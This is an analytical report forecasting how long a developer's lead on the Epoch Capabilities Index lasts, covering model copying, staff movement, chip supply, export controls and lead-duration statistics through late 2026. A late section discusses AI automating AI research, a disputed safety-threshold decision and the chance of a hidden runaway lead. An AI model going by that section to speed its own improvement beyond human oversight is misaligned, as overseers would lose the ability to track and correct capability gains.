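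- Copying shortens a follower's lag more than it shortens the leader's spell. DeepSeek trained one 32-billion-parameter model by trial and error, and it scored 47% on a mathematics competition. Training the same base model on R1's answers raised the score to 72.6%, but R1 itself scored 79.8%. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said that MiniMax had turned to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic is accusing its competitors here, so its figures need caution, but fast copying would help explain why Chinese developers stay within months of the frontier without leading the index.

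- Staff who leave can take years of know-how with them. Franco and Filson report that about a quarter of the new disk-drive firms in Christensen's study came from employees leaving existing ones. Technically advanced firms produced more of these "spin-outs", while larger firms did not. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and took the lead from OpenAI three years later. California, where both companies are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. In its *State of Talent Report* (2025), the investment firm SignalFire estimated that OpenAI engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as the reverse. Hiring doesn't guarantee a quick recovery, though. Meta recruited heavily from OpenAI and other rivals in the summer of 2025, and a year later it was still about six months behind.

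- Learning by doing favours the leader if experience is hard to buy or copy. So far the barrier seems modest. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by the summer of 2025 its Grok 4 had tied with o3, though not with OpenAI's Pro models. This could change if developers use their best private models to speed up their own research, because the leader's advantage would then feed on itself.

- Switching costs protect sales much more than capability. In a 2025 survey of 150 technical leaders by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, only 11% had changed their AI supplier in the previous year. Yet Menlo estimated that OpenAI's share of business use had fallen from 50% in 2023 to 25%, behind Anthropic's 32%, at a time when OpenAI led the capability index. Customers may rarely switch completely, but they can send new work elsewhere.

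- More close rivals mean shorter leads, even if each of them is much weaker than the leader. If the leader produces record-breaking models three times as often as each of five rivals, the next record will still come from a rival 62.5% of the time. On 31 August 2026, seven developers were within about six months of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, judging by the gap in points. Lerner's evidence suggests that firms this close behind keep racing, but "close" in disk drives may not mean the same number of months as it does in AI.

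## How shared chip supply affects AI leads

Taiwan's TSMC manufactures the AI chips that Nvidia, Google and Amazon design, and all the leading American AI developers train their models on some mix of these chips. A challenger can rent the same hardware as the leader if it has the money and enough capacity is available. American export controls restrict which chips Chinese developers can buy. Shared supply may therefore shorten the leads that American companies hold over each other, and export controls may lengthen the American lead over China.

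### How a chip reaches a developer

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. TSMC uses these machines to make processors. It then mounts the processors on a shared base with high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, so that data can move quickly between them. This packaging method is called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). Large cloud companies buy most of the finished chips and rent computing time to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

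Several of these stages were short of capacity in late 2026. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that TSMC could not meet demand for its 3 nm and 2 nm processes or for CoWoS. Nvidia and Apple dominated the orders, though Amazon had recently won more 3 nm capacity for its own AI chips. Industry estimates in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* put TSMC's capacity at 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 for 2027. Expansion is slow, partly because chipmakers now wait up to eight months for new equipment instead of three to six. Testing also takes longer with each generation. Nvidia's Blackwell chips reportedly take three to four times as long to test as its earlier Hopper chips, and its new Rubin chips could take seven times as long.

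A few companies buy most AI chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and early 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

### How much computing power each developer has

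Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but it rents much of it to other companies and uses some of the rest for advertising and search. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five largest American AI developers had for research, training and serving customers in December 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

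| Developer | Main chips | Main source | Millions of H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nvidia | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | Google TPU | Google | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | Amazon Trainium, Google TPU, Nvidia | Amazon, Google | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Nvidia | Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Nvidia | its own data centres | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

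These estimates are rough because developers rarely reveal which chips they use, and Epoch AI has to work mostly from electricity capacity and spending. The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. Measuring computing power in H100s is also crude. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts one of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 H100s because its peak rate of 8-bit operations is 2.3 times as high. This ignores differences in memory and software, which affect how much of that peak a developer can use.

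Total computing power also includes the chips used to answer customers' questions. OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. Anthropic would have matched OpenAI's research computing with a smaller total if it had devoted 73% of its chips to research and training, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

OpenAI's computing advantage over Anthropic may have disappeared since December. OpenAI planned to triple its spending on computing in 2026, to about $50 billion, but Anthropic reportedly spent twice as much in the second quarter as in the first. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts that each company would have 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity by the end of the year.

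### Converting computing power into months

Suppose the largest training runs grow fivefold every year, and a follower always uses half as much computation as the leader. The follower will reach the leader's present level once its own runs have doubled in size, which takes about five months. The general rule is

lag in months = 12 × log(leader's computation / follower's computation) / log(yearly growth)

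Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold each year, though it has little data on closed models after early 2025.

Developers also find better algorithms, which let them reach the same result with less computation. Researchers usually combine the two as *effective compute*, the training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If each year computation grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A follower with half the computation and the same algorithms is then only about three months behind.

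| Yearly growth in computation | Twice the computation, fixed algorithms | Tenfold, fixed algorithms | Twice the computation, algorithms improving 3 times a year | Tenfold, algorithms improving 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | 40 months | 4.6 months | 15 months |
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 25 months | 3.8 months | 13 months |
| 4 times | 6 months | 20 months | 3.3 months | 11 months |
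| 5 times | 5.2 months | 17 months | 3.1 months | 10 months |

The rate at which algorithms improve is uncertain. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of language modelling halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, but their range ran from five months to 14. If computation grows fivefold a year, that range makes a doubling of computation equal to between 2.5 and 3.8 months of progress, so the exact rate makes little difference.

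The size of the lead depends much more on whether everyone has the same algorithms. If the leader has twice the follower's compute and a secret method that makes training 50% more efficient, it has three times the follower's effective compute, and its lead grows from three months to almost five.

By this calculation, OpenAI's advantage in computation in December 2025 was equivalent to less than two months of progress over Anthropic and between four and five months over SpaceXAI. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has been rising by 14 points a year, so twice the computation should add between 3 and 4 points, and ten times the computation about 12.

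### Grok 4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and six similar models

xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, is a poor fit for this calculation. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained it with 5 × 10^26 operations, the largest published estimate at the time and nearly eight times its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out a month later. That much extra computation should have put Grok 4 about nine months ahead. Instead it tied with OpenAI's o3 and scored 2.9 points less than GPT-5.

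xAI said it had spent an unusually large amount of computation on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. That may have improved Grok's general ability less than the same computation spent in other ways. The estimates could also be wrong. Epoch labels both of them "speculative", and if the figure for Grok 4 is 2.8 times too high while the one for GPT-5 is 2.8 times too low, the two models used the same amount.

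DeepSeek V4 Pro did better than expected for its training computation. It scored 149.7 in April 2026, almost the same as GPT-5 eight and a half months earlier, with an estimated seventh of GPT-5's training computation. With algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, a model trained with that much computation should have taken 21 months to catch up.

DeepSeek may have better algorithms than that rate implies, or it may have trained on the answers of stronger models or tuned its model to the public benchmarks in the index. But an error in Epoch's estimate of the computation used for GPT-5 could explain the whole difference. If the true figure is a third of that estimate, the expected delay falls from 21 months to nine, very close to what happened.

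A group of open-weight models gives a cleaner test, because their developers publish enough detail for better estimates. Between July and December 2025, developers released six such models that each took between 4.2 and 4.9 × 10^24 operations to train, by Epoch's estimates:

| Model | Released | Operations (× 10^24) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (July version) | July | 4.8 | 145.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August | 4.9 | 140.6 |
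| GLM-4.6 | September | 4.4 | 141.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November | 4.2 | 146.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December | 4.2 | 146.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | December | 4.4 | 143.8 |

The scores differ by up to 6 points, which is as much as a threefold difference in computation should produce. The model with the most computation scored lowest. Six points is about five months of progress, more than the usual gap between OpenAI and Anthropic. An outsider who knew exactly how much computation each company used would still often guess the wrong leader.

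### Whether the developer with the most chips leads

No published study seems to test directly whether a developer's share of computing power predicts its capability rank, but the December 2025 estimates allow a rough check. At the end of December, OpenAI had the highest ECI score (154.7), followed by Google DeepMind (153.4), Anthropic (149.6) and xAI (147.1). Meta was almost certainly fifth, because its newest model was still Llama 4, from April. The order by computing power was the same, except that Meta was fourth and xAI fifth. A random order of the five developers would match at least this closely only about 4% of the time.

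By 31 August 2026, developers' scores matched their computing power less closely. Anthropic, third in computing power in December, had the top score. The Chinese developer Moonshot was ahead of Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta, although it almost certainly had far fewer chips than any of them.

A developer with a good model also earns the money to rent more chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and in April it signed new deals with Amazon and Google for several gigawatts of capacity. Those deals cannot explain why it took the lead, because in February its staff were already using Claude Mythos Preview, a model about as strong as the one that topped the index in the summer.

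### Rivals who rent from each other

Shared suppliers prevent some leads from forming. If Nvidia designs a chip that is twice as fast, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI can all buy or rent it, so none of them gains a lasting advantage from it. In most older races, such as those in rockets and mainframe computers, each competitor had to build much of its own technology.

AI developers also rent computing capacity from their competitors. Anthropic uses Google's chips, and in spring 2026 it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates the price at up to $15 billion a year.

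That deal also shows how a rental market can widen gaps. On the December figures, Anthropic had 1.9 times as much computing power as SpaceXAI. Moving Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI to Anthropic would raise the ratio to 4.7 and Anthropic's advantage from three months to seven. SpaceXAI was expanding Colossus 2 at the same time, so the real ratio probably changed less. Chips tend to go to whichever company can earn the most from them, and in 2026 that was usually a company already near the top.

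### Buying early in a shortage

When chips are scarce, a developer can't close a gap just by spending more, because others have already reserved next year's supply. By late October 2026, Nvidia had promised to buy $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The latest increase came mainly from multi-year memory contracts. Nvidia has also said it may pay suppliers in advance. NDTV's *As AI Pushes Growth Of Semiconductors, Chip Packaging Gets Competitive* cites an industry executive who said Nvidia was already spending billions of dollars to expand packaging at SPIL, a Taiwanese company.

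Nvidia sells to nearly everyone, so its reservations of memory and packaging capacity mostly hurt rival chip designers. They affect AI developers indirectly. Google DeepMind and Anthropic, for example, need Google and Amazon to get enough of both for the chips they design. The allocation can also change. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reported that Morgan Stanley expected AMD's share of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall.

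Late buyers pay more. TSMC customers who want more than their original allocation may pay up to 25% more in 2027. The hourly price of renting a chip had already risen about 30% by May 2026. At that price, a developer with a fixed budget would get 23% less computation, which would set it back just over a month on the 15-times-a-year calculation. A developer could absorb that delay, but being unable to rent 100,000 chips at any price would be much worse.

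When a lead lasts only weeks, ordering chips early is more likely to determine which companies can still compete in two years than which one leads next month. A company that tops the index today might use the extra revenue to sign a contract within a few months, but the data centre may not be ready for another year or more. By then the lead will probably have changed hands several times.

The shortage could also make each advantage last longer. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples, Epoch AI calculates that their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as the chip industry. If the computation used in training runs then only doubled each year, a rival with half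 as much would be 4.6 months behind instead of 3.1, even if algorithms kept improving at the same rate.

### New chips and bunched releases

A new generation of chips might cause developers to release better models at about the same time. Nvidia began volume shipments of its Vera Rubin systems in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. The systems brought in nearly $20 billion, almost a fifth of its data-centre revenue. Large cloud companies had them running in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. Since several developers rent from the same clouds, they could all start larger training runs within weeks of each other.

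Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released four major models between 9 and 18 November. A simpler explanation than a shared new chip is that developers hurry to respond to each other's releases. Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform is an unlikely cause, because developers would have had only a few months to train and test a model on it. Google also trains on its own chips, which arrive on a different schedule.

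Lead changes in the ECI record show no sign of bunching. The 15 finished spells in the lead between February 2024 and April 2026 lasted 52 days on average, with a standard deviation of 24 days. If the lead changed at random moments, those two numbers would be about equal, and bunching would make the standard deviation larger than the average. The changes were more evenly spaced than chance would produce. This test includes only releases that took the lead, so it would miss a cluster of models that all fell short.

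### Export controls and China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, not counting smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's share at about an eighth, counting smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

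The five large American cloud companies own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power, at least 5.6 times China's share of one eighth. The effective-compute calculation converts this ratio to a Chinese lag of about eight months, close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI found on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The agreement may be a coincidence, because the ratio covers all uses of AI chips in both countries rather than the size of their largest training runs.

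Chip export controls could widen the gap between American and Chinese AI. If American training runs grew fivefold a year and Chinese ones threefold, China would fall another two months behind every year, even if both used the same algorithms. This hasn't clearly happened so far. China's lag has varied between 4 and 14 months since 2023 without rising steadily, probably because Chinese developers can still copy much of what American ones discover.

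American policy has also changed direction repeatedly. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a chip two generations behind its best. By May 2026 the government had approved sales of 272,000 older chips to Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, according to licensing data described in Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter to October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

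China has also restricted these chips, to encourage its companies to use domestic ones. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Together they would have about as much computing power as SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025. If China has 2.5 million H100-equivalents, an eighth of Epoch's estimate of the world total, these chips would add 24% to its computing power, worth about one month. However, the 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales of $2.4 billion. Those sales would put each chip at $4,000, far below the price of an H200, so most of the chips must have been sold in other quarters or not sold at all.

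On 19 November 2026, a US rule took effect that covers chips Chinese companies rent abroad (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said it wanted to stop companies from evading export controls through data centres in third countries. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company headquartered in China access to more than a set amount of computing power. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a calculation that the limit equals about 750 H100s.

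This is far too few chips to train a leading model. If each H100 does 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40% of its 16-bit peak, 750 of them would need a year to train DeepSeek V4 Pro and seven years to train GPT-5. The limit applies to a single data centre or several linked ones, so a Chinese company might still run many smaller jobs at separate sites. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must also keep records of how data centres check who owns their customers. The rule also covers access through intermediaries, so it will work only if those checks find the real owners.

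China's alternative is to make its own chips. Chinese chipmakers supplied nearly 41% of the 4 million AI processor cards shipped in the country in 2025, including about 812,000 from Huawei, according to market data reported by The Decoder. Bernstein analysts expected Nvidia's share of the Chinese market to fall from 66% in 2024 to around 8% in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia China market share to drastically decrease*.

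A large share of a small market still leaves China short of computing power. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, calculates that Huawei would produce only 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The calculation assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025. CFR considered that assumption very aggressive, but the later count was 812,000. If the forecast for Nvidia's growth is also right, Huawei will fall further behind even as its output doubles every year.

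Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* identifies two bottlenecks: controls on chipmaking equipment make large-scale production expensive, and the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, however, argues that the controls have coincided with faster Chinese chip production and with work on models that need less computation. Both trends could have other causes, but if scarcity does lead Chinese developers to train more efficiently, the controls will partly defeat their own purpose.

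### What happened when three chipmakers shared one supplier

Competing chipmakers all depend on one company, ASML, for EUV lithography machines. Older machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm, so chipmakers need several passes to print the finest patterns. EUV machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm and can print many of those patterns in one pass. EUV lithography took decades to develop, and in 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung all bought shares in ASML to help pay for it. Intel bought 15% of the company, TSMC 5% and Samsung 3%.

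Intel, the largest investor, was the last of the three to use the EUV machines in volume. Samsung used them for its 7 nm process in 2018, TSMC followed in 2019, and Intel reached volume use in 2023. Intel had designed its troubled 10 nm process before EUV was reliable enough for mass production.

But TSMC passed Intel in 2018 without EUV. Its first 7 nm process used the same older machines that Intel had, and TSMC was better at getting working chips out of them. EUV then helped TSMC stay ahead, because TSMC adopted the machines earlier and bought more of them. TSMC says it had about half of the world's EUV machines in 2020.

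Getting new machines first did not restore Intel's lead either. In December 2023, ASML shipped Intel the first of its next generation of machines, which print even finer patterns. TSMC decided to wait, but three years later it still made the densest chips.

Companies that could not buy the machines fared much worse. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. The Dutch government licensed one sale in 2018 but, after American pressure, declined to renew the licence the next year. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, produced 7 nm chips with older machines by 2022, about four years after TSMC. This is consistent with the pattern in AI. The lead passes between American companies that can all rent similar chips, while Chinese companies, which have less access to them, have never led the ECI.

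A shortage of chips can determine who leads in AI more directly than a shortage of EUV machines could determine who made the best chips. An AI developer with a second data centre can train a larger model, and one that doubles its computing power can expect to gain about three months on its rivals. A second EUV machine lets a chipmaker produce more chips, but not denser ones, so Intel could not have caught up with TSMC in 2018 by ordering twice as many machines.

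## Estimating how long an AI lead will last

The developer leading the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) on 1 December 2026 has about a 44% chance of keeping the lead for 90 days, until 1 March 2027, and about a 23% chance of keeping it for 180 days, until 30 May. These estimates are based on how often AI developers have lost the lead before, adjusted for evidence from other technologies and for conditions in late 2026.

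### Writing a question that can be scored

Forecasters can disagree about who was ahead even when they agree on every release, because scores change afterwards. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Epoch AI had ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first with 161 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro second with 160. That was Anthropic's first lead since June 2024. But GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead in Epoch's study of past leads, and Fable 5 is ahead again in the data Epoch downloaded on 1 September.

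The Artificial Analysis index changed even more in September. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* describes three versions in about a week, which turned a clear Anthropic lead into a tie:

| Version | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 66 | 61 |
| 4.2 | 57 | 55 |
| 4.3 | 53 | 53 |

Deciding who leads requires a rule for breaking ties. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that Astra reached 53 at about 40% of Fable 5.1's cost per task, so breaking the tie by cost would have made OpenAI the leader.

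The forecast here uses these rules:

- The measure is the general ECI, using the central score of each developer's best publicly available model. OpenAI's Pro models count.
- One download of Epoch's data on 30 June 2027 settles everything, including who led on 1 December. Epoch had scored Fable 5 within about a week of its release, so a month should be long enough for the last models to get scores.
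- Any higher score takes the lead, from the day of the model's release. In a tie, the developer that already had the lead keeps it.
- The developer must keep the lead without a break.

Requiring a minimum margin of 2 points would make the result less sensitive to refits. But only three of the changes of developer since June 2024 would have met that margin by June 2026, which is too few to estimate a rate.

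### A first estimate from AI's own record

The lead passed from one developer to another eight times between 29 February 2024 and 9 June 2026. That is eight changes in 831 days, or one every 104 days. If the hazard rate (the chance per day that the current spell ends) is constant, then

chance of keeping the lead for t days = e^(−t / mean spell)

With a mean of 104 days, this gives 42% for 90 days and 18% for 180.

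That calculation counts one change too many. The 831 days begin with the first of the eight changes, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4. Only seven spells ended after that, so the mean is 119 days and the chances are 47% and 22%. The 831 days rightly include the 180 days of OpenAI's unfinished spell, because OpenAI could have lost the lead on any of those days.

Starting the count at GPT-4's release instead adds 352 days and one more change of leader. The mean lead becomes 148 days, and the chances rise to 54% and 30%. But GPT-4 had few serious competitors in 2023, so its year in the lead is a poor guide to how long a lead would last in 2027.

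### Different rates for OpenAI and its rivals

The pooled rate combines OpenAI's spells with everyone else's, although the two groups differ greatly. The table applies the same formula to each group separately, first with the record up to June and then up to December.

| Leader | Days in the lead | Spells ended | Mean spell | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, record to 9 June | 662 | 3 | 221 days | 67% | 44% |
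| Rivals, record to 9 June | 169 | 4 | 42 days | 12% | 1% |
| OpenAI, if it leads on 1 December | 743 | 5 | 149 days | 55% | 30% |
| Anthropic, if it leads on 1 December | 277 (all rivals) | 5 | 55 days | 20% | 4% |

The December rows use Epoch's September scores for the summer. Fable 5 ended OpenAI's 180-day lead on 9 June, and Anthropic then led for 86 days, until GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September. OpenAI then led for 67 days. The October tie between Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 does not count as a change. Claude Fable 5.2 probably took the lead on 9 November, since it appears to be one of the top two models. GPT-6.2 Astra may have taken it back on 17 November.

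OpenAI's mean spell in the lead fell by a third in less than six months because two more of its spells ended. The estimate still rests on only five endings, so it is very uncertain. A 90% range for the rate at which OpenAI's spells end implies a 33% to 79% chance that its lead lasts 90 days, and an 11% to 62% chance that it lasts 180 days.

The hazard may not be constant either. OpenAI has had six finished spells in the lead, counting GPT-4's. Two ended within 72 days, and the other four lasted at least 180. The formula predicts fewer long spells than that. None of the five finished spells by OpenAI's rivals reached 90 days, though Anthropic's last one came within four days of it.

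Requiring an unbroken lead makes a large difference to OpenAI's odds, because it has usually regained the lead quickly. If OpenAI leads on 1 December, the record will show that it loses the lead after 149 days on average and regains it after 44. At those rates, it would have a 79% chance of being in first place on 1 March, but only a 55% chance of having been there the whole time. A government choosing a supplier may care about the 79% figure, but the 55% figure is more useful for a company whose promise to pause depends on staying ahead.

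### Comparing AI with slower technologies

A supercomputer that reaches number one typically stays there for 18 months, 11 times as long as an AI model does. But AI also improves faster, so a fairer comparison divides each spell by the time the technology takes to double its performance.

AI capability has no obvious unit for measuring doubling times, so the table uses task length. Task length doubles about every 4.3 months, based on Epoch AI's rough rule that 5 ECI points equal one doubling. The hardware doubling times are those given earlier.

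| Lead | Typical finished spell | Doubling time | Spell in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, by model | 7 weeks | 4.3 months | 0.4 |
| AI, by developer | 11 weeks | 4.3 months | 0.6 |
| Supercomputers, by machine | 18 months | 16 months | 1.1 |
| Supercomputers, by country | 2 years | 16 months | 1.5 |
| Chip density, by company | 18 months and over 9 years | 33 months | 0.5 and over 3.3 |
| DRAM revenue, by company | 9 months and 33 years | 41 months | 0.2 and 9.7 |
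| DRAM revenue, by country | 14 years | 25 months | 6.7 |

Leads in AI still look short, but no longer extraordinarily so. The difference in lead length between AI models and supercomputers shrinks from a factor of 11 to a factor of three. Part of the remaining difference comes from the counting rules, because upgrading a supercomputer doesn't end its time in the lead.

Among countries, by contrast, the American lead in AI is already long when measured in doublings. The United States has led the ECI since March 2023, and the top score has risen by about 43 points in that time, or between eight and nine doublings. The longest national lead in supercomputing, which the United States held from 2004 to 2010, lasted four and a half doublings.

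A different measure of AI progress would change these results. A seven-week spell is 0.3 doublings of the computation used in the largest training runs, which grows fivefold a year, or 0.5 doublings of effective compute, which grows 15-fold a year. Measured in doublings, AI models' spells are therefore two to four times shorter than supercomputers', depending on the unit.

The measures also differ on past growth. Epoch AI found that growth in the top ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's measure of task length sped up by only 40%, in October 2024. Lengthening today's doubling time by 90% to reflect the earlier, slower growth gives GPT-4 a lead of 1.4 doublings, while lengthening it by 40% gives 1.9. By either estimate, GPT-4 led for more doublings than a typical supercomputer does.

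The ECI score is the one unit that cannot be used, because its zero point is arbitrary. A model with 160 points is not twice as capable as one with 80. Someone who ignored this would calculate that a score of 170 takes 12 years to double at 14 points a year, and wrongly conclude that AI leads are about a hundred times shorter than supercomputer leads.

Companies that build supercomputers are the closest hardware comparison for a forecast about AI developers. The lead passed from one builder to another 19 times in 33 years, and each lead lasted an average of 21 months, or 1.3 doublings in performance. At AI's pace, 1.3 doublings take about 170 days, so a lead would have a 59% chance of lasting at least 90 days and a 35% chance of lasting at least 180.

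That is almost the same as OpenAI's own record, so it hardly affects the forecast for OpenAI. It affects Anthropic's forecast more, because that estimate depends on five short spells, two of them Google's. Supercomputers are a loose analogy because governments buy them one at a time, so giving them a quarter of the weight seems enough. This changes OpenAI's chances to 56% and 31%, and Anthropic's to 29% and 12%.

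### Rivals, releases and computing power

More rivals and more releases should shorten a lead, but most releases don't pass the leader. Epoch's data list 18 new models from developers other than Anthropic between 9 June and 1 September 2026, and none passed Fable 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came closest, 1.4 points behind.

A useful way to estimate whether a lead will last is to count the flagship models that rivals are likely to release. If there are k of them and each has a chance p of taking the lead, the leader's chance of keeping it is (1 − p)^k. If p is 30%, the leader has a 49% chance of staying ahead of two flagships and a 24% chance of staying ahead of four. The formula assumes that the releases are independent, but close successors are not. Artificial Analysis (2026) describes Google's Gemini 4 Neon as only a small improvement over its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon, so if Carbon failed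 to take the lead, Neon would probably fail too.

One release can be enough to overtake a rival, though. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 56.3% on a coding test called FrontierSWE v2, 9 percentage points behind GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2, released ten weeks after Fable 5.1, scored 69.9%, 4 points ahead of Astra.

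A leader that releases nothing is also likely to lose the lead, because the top score rises by 3.5 points in a typical 90 days and recent leads have been smaller than that. Predicting whose model will set the next record is much harder. For a record-setting model released on 1 January 2027, Epoch's trend gives a 90% prediction interval from 166.2 to 176.4. That range equals almost nine months of progress, far more than the usual gap between OpenAI and Anthropic.

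The earlier calculation valued OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic in computing power at less than two months of progress, and that advantage may now be gone. The two companies have also traded the lead since June, and neither has held it for as long as 90 days. This suggests that OpenAI's long leads in 2024 and 2025 overstate its present advantage, and that its rivals' short leads understate Anthropic's.

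The size of the correction is a judgement. Raising OpenAI's hazard by a third lowers its chances to 46% and 21%. Lowering Anthropic's by 15% raises its chances to 35% and 16%. The new chance of survival is the old one raised to the power of the hazard multiplier, so OpenAI's 46% is 0.56^(4/3).

### AI that speeds up AI research

A developer can use its best model to build the next one. If the leader's model is better at research than its rivals' models, the leader improves faster and its lead grows. Its next model then speeds up research further. This feedback loop is the main reason to think future leads could last much longer than past ones.

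Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. The share doesn't measure how much faster research went. Even if Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

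The speed-up could be larger because Claude also helps with work that people lead. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports METR's estimate that AI makes research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. That estimate is for an unreleased model more advanced than the one behind Fable 5.2. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of its safety thresholds for automated research, but Mowshowitz argues that, given METR's estimate, it should have treated the threshold as crossed.

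If all of Anthropic's progress were 1.9 times as fast and its rivals' were unchanged, it would gain about 6 extra ECI points on them in 180 days, which would be a very large lead by recent standards. But faster research doesn't speed up data centre construction. If computation still grows fivefold a year and only the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms speeds up, total progress is 37% faster and the extra gain is 2.5 points. If AI also makes OpenAI's research 1.5 times as fast, Anthropic's extra gain on OpenAI falls to about one point.

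Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, which limits the total gain it can produce. Suppose a first improvement is worth 2 points, and each improvement speeds up research enough to produce another one half as large. The total is 2 + 1 + 0.5 and so on, which never exceeds 4 points. If each improvement produced one at least as large as itself, the total would have no limit, and a lead of a few weeks could become permanent.

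Even a runaway lead might not appear on the ECI. If a company's best model is most valuable for its own research, the company has a reason to keep that model private. A rival could then take first place on the public index while actually falling further behind.

This forecast includes a guessed 5% chance that the developer leading on 1 December widens its lead and stays ahead on the index for the full 180 days. Including this chance adds 2 to 4 percentage points to each estimate.

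| Stage of the estimate | OpenAI, 90 days | OpenAI, 180 days | Anthropic, 90 days | Anthropic, 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's own record | 55% | 30% | 20% | 4% |
| Supercomputers given a quarter of the weight | 56% | 31% | 29% | 12% |
| Conditions in late 2026 | 46% | 21% | 35% | 16% |
| Chance of a runaway lead | 48% | 25% | 39% | 20% |

The evidence on who leads is mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra entered the Artificial Analysis index in second place, but it ranked ahead of Fable 5.2 on GDPx. If each developer is equally likely to be ahead, the averages are 44% and 23%, close to the results of the quick calculation based on eight changes in 831 days. The extra work mostly changed the estimates for each company. Using the June record alone would have given OpenAI's lead a 67% chance of lasting 90 days and Anthropic's a 12% chance.

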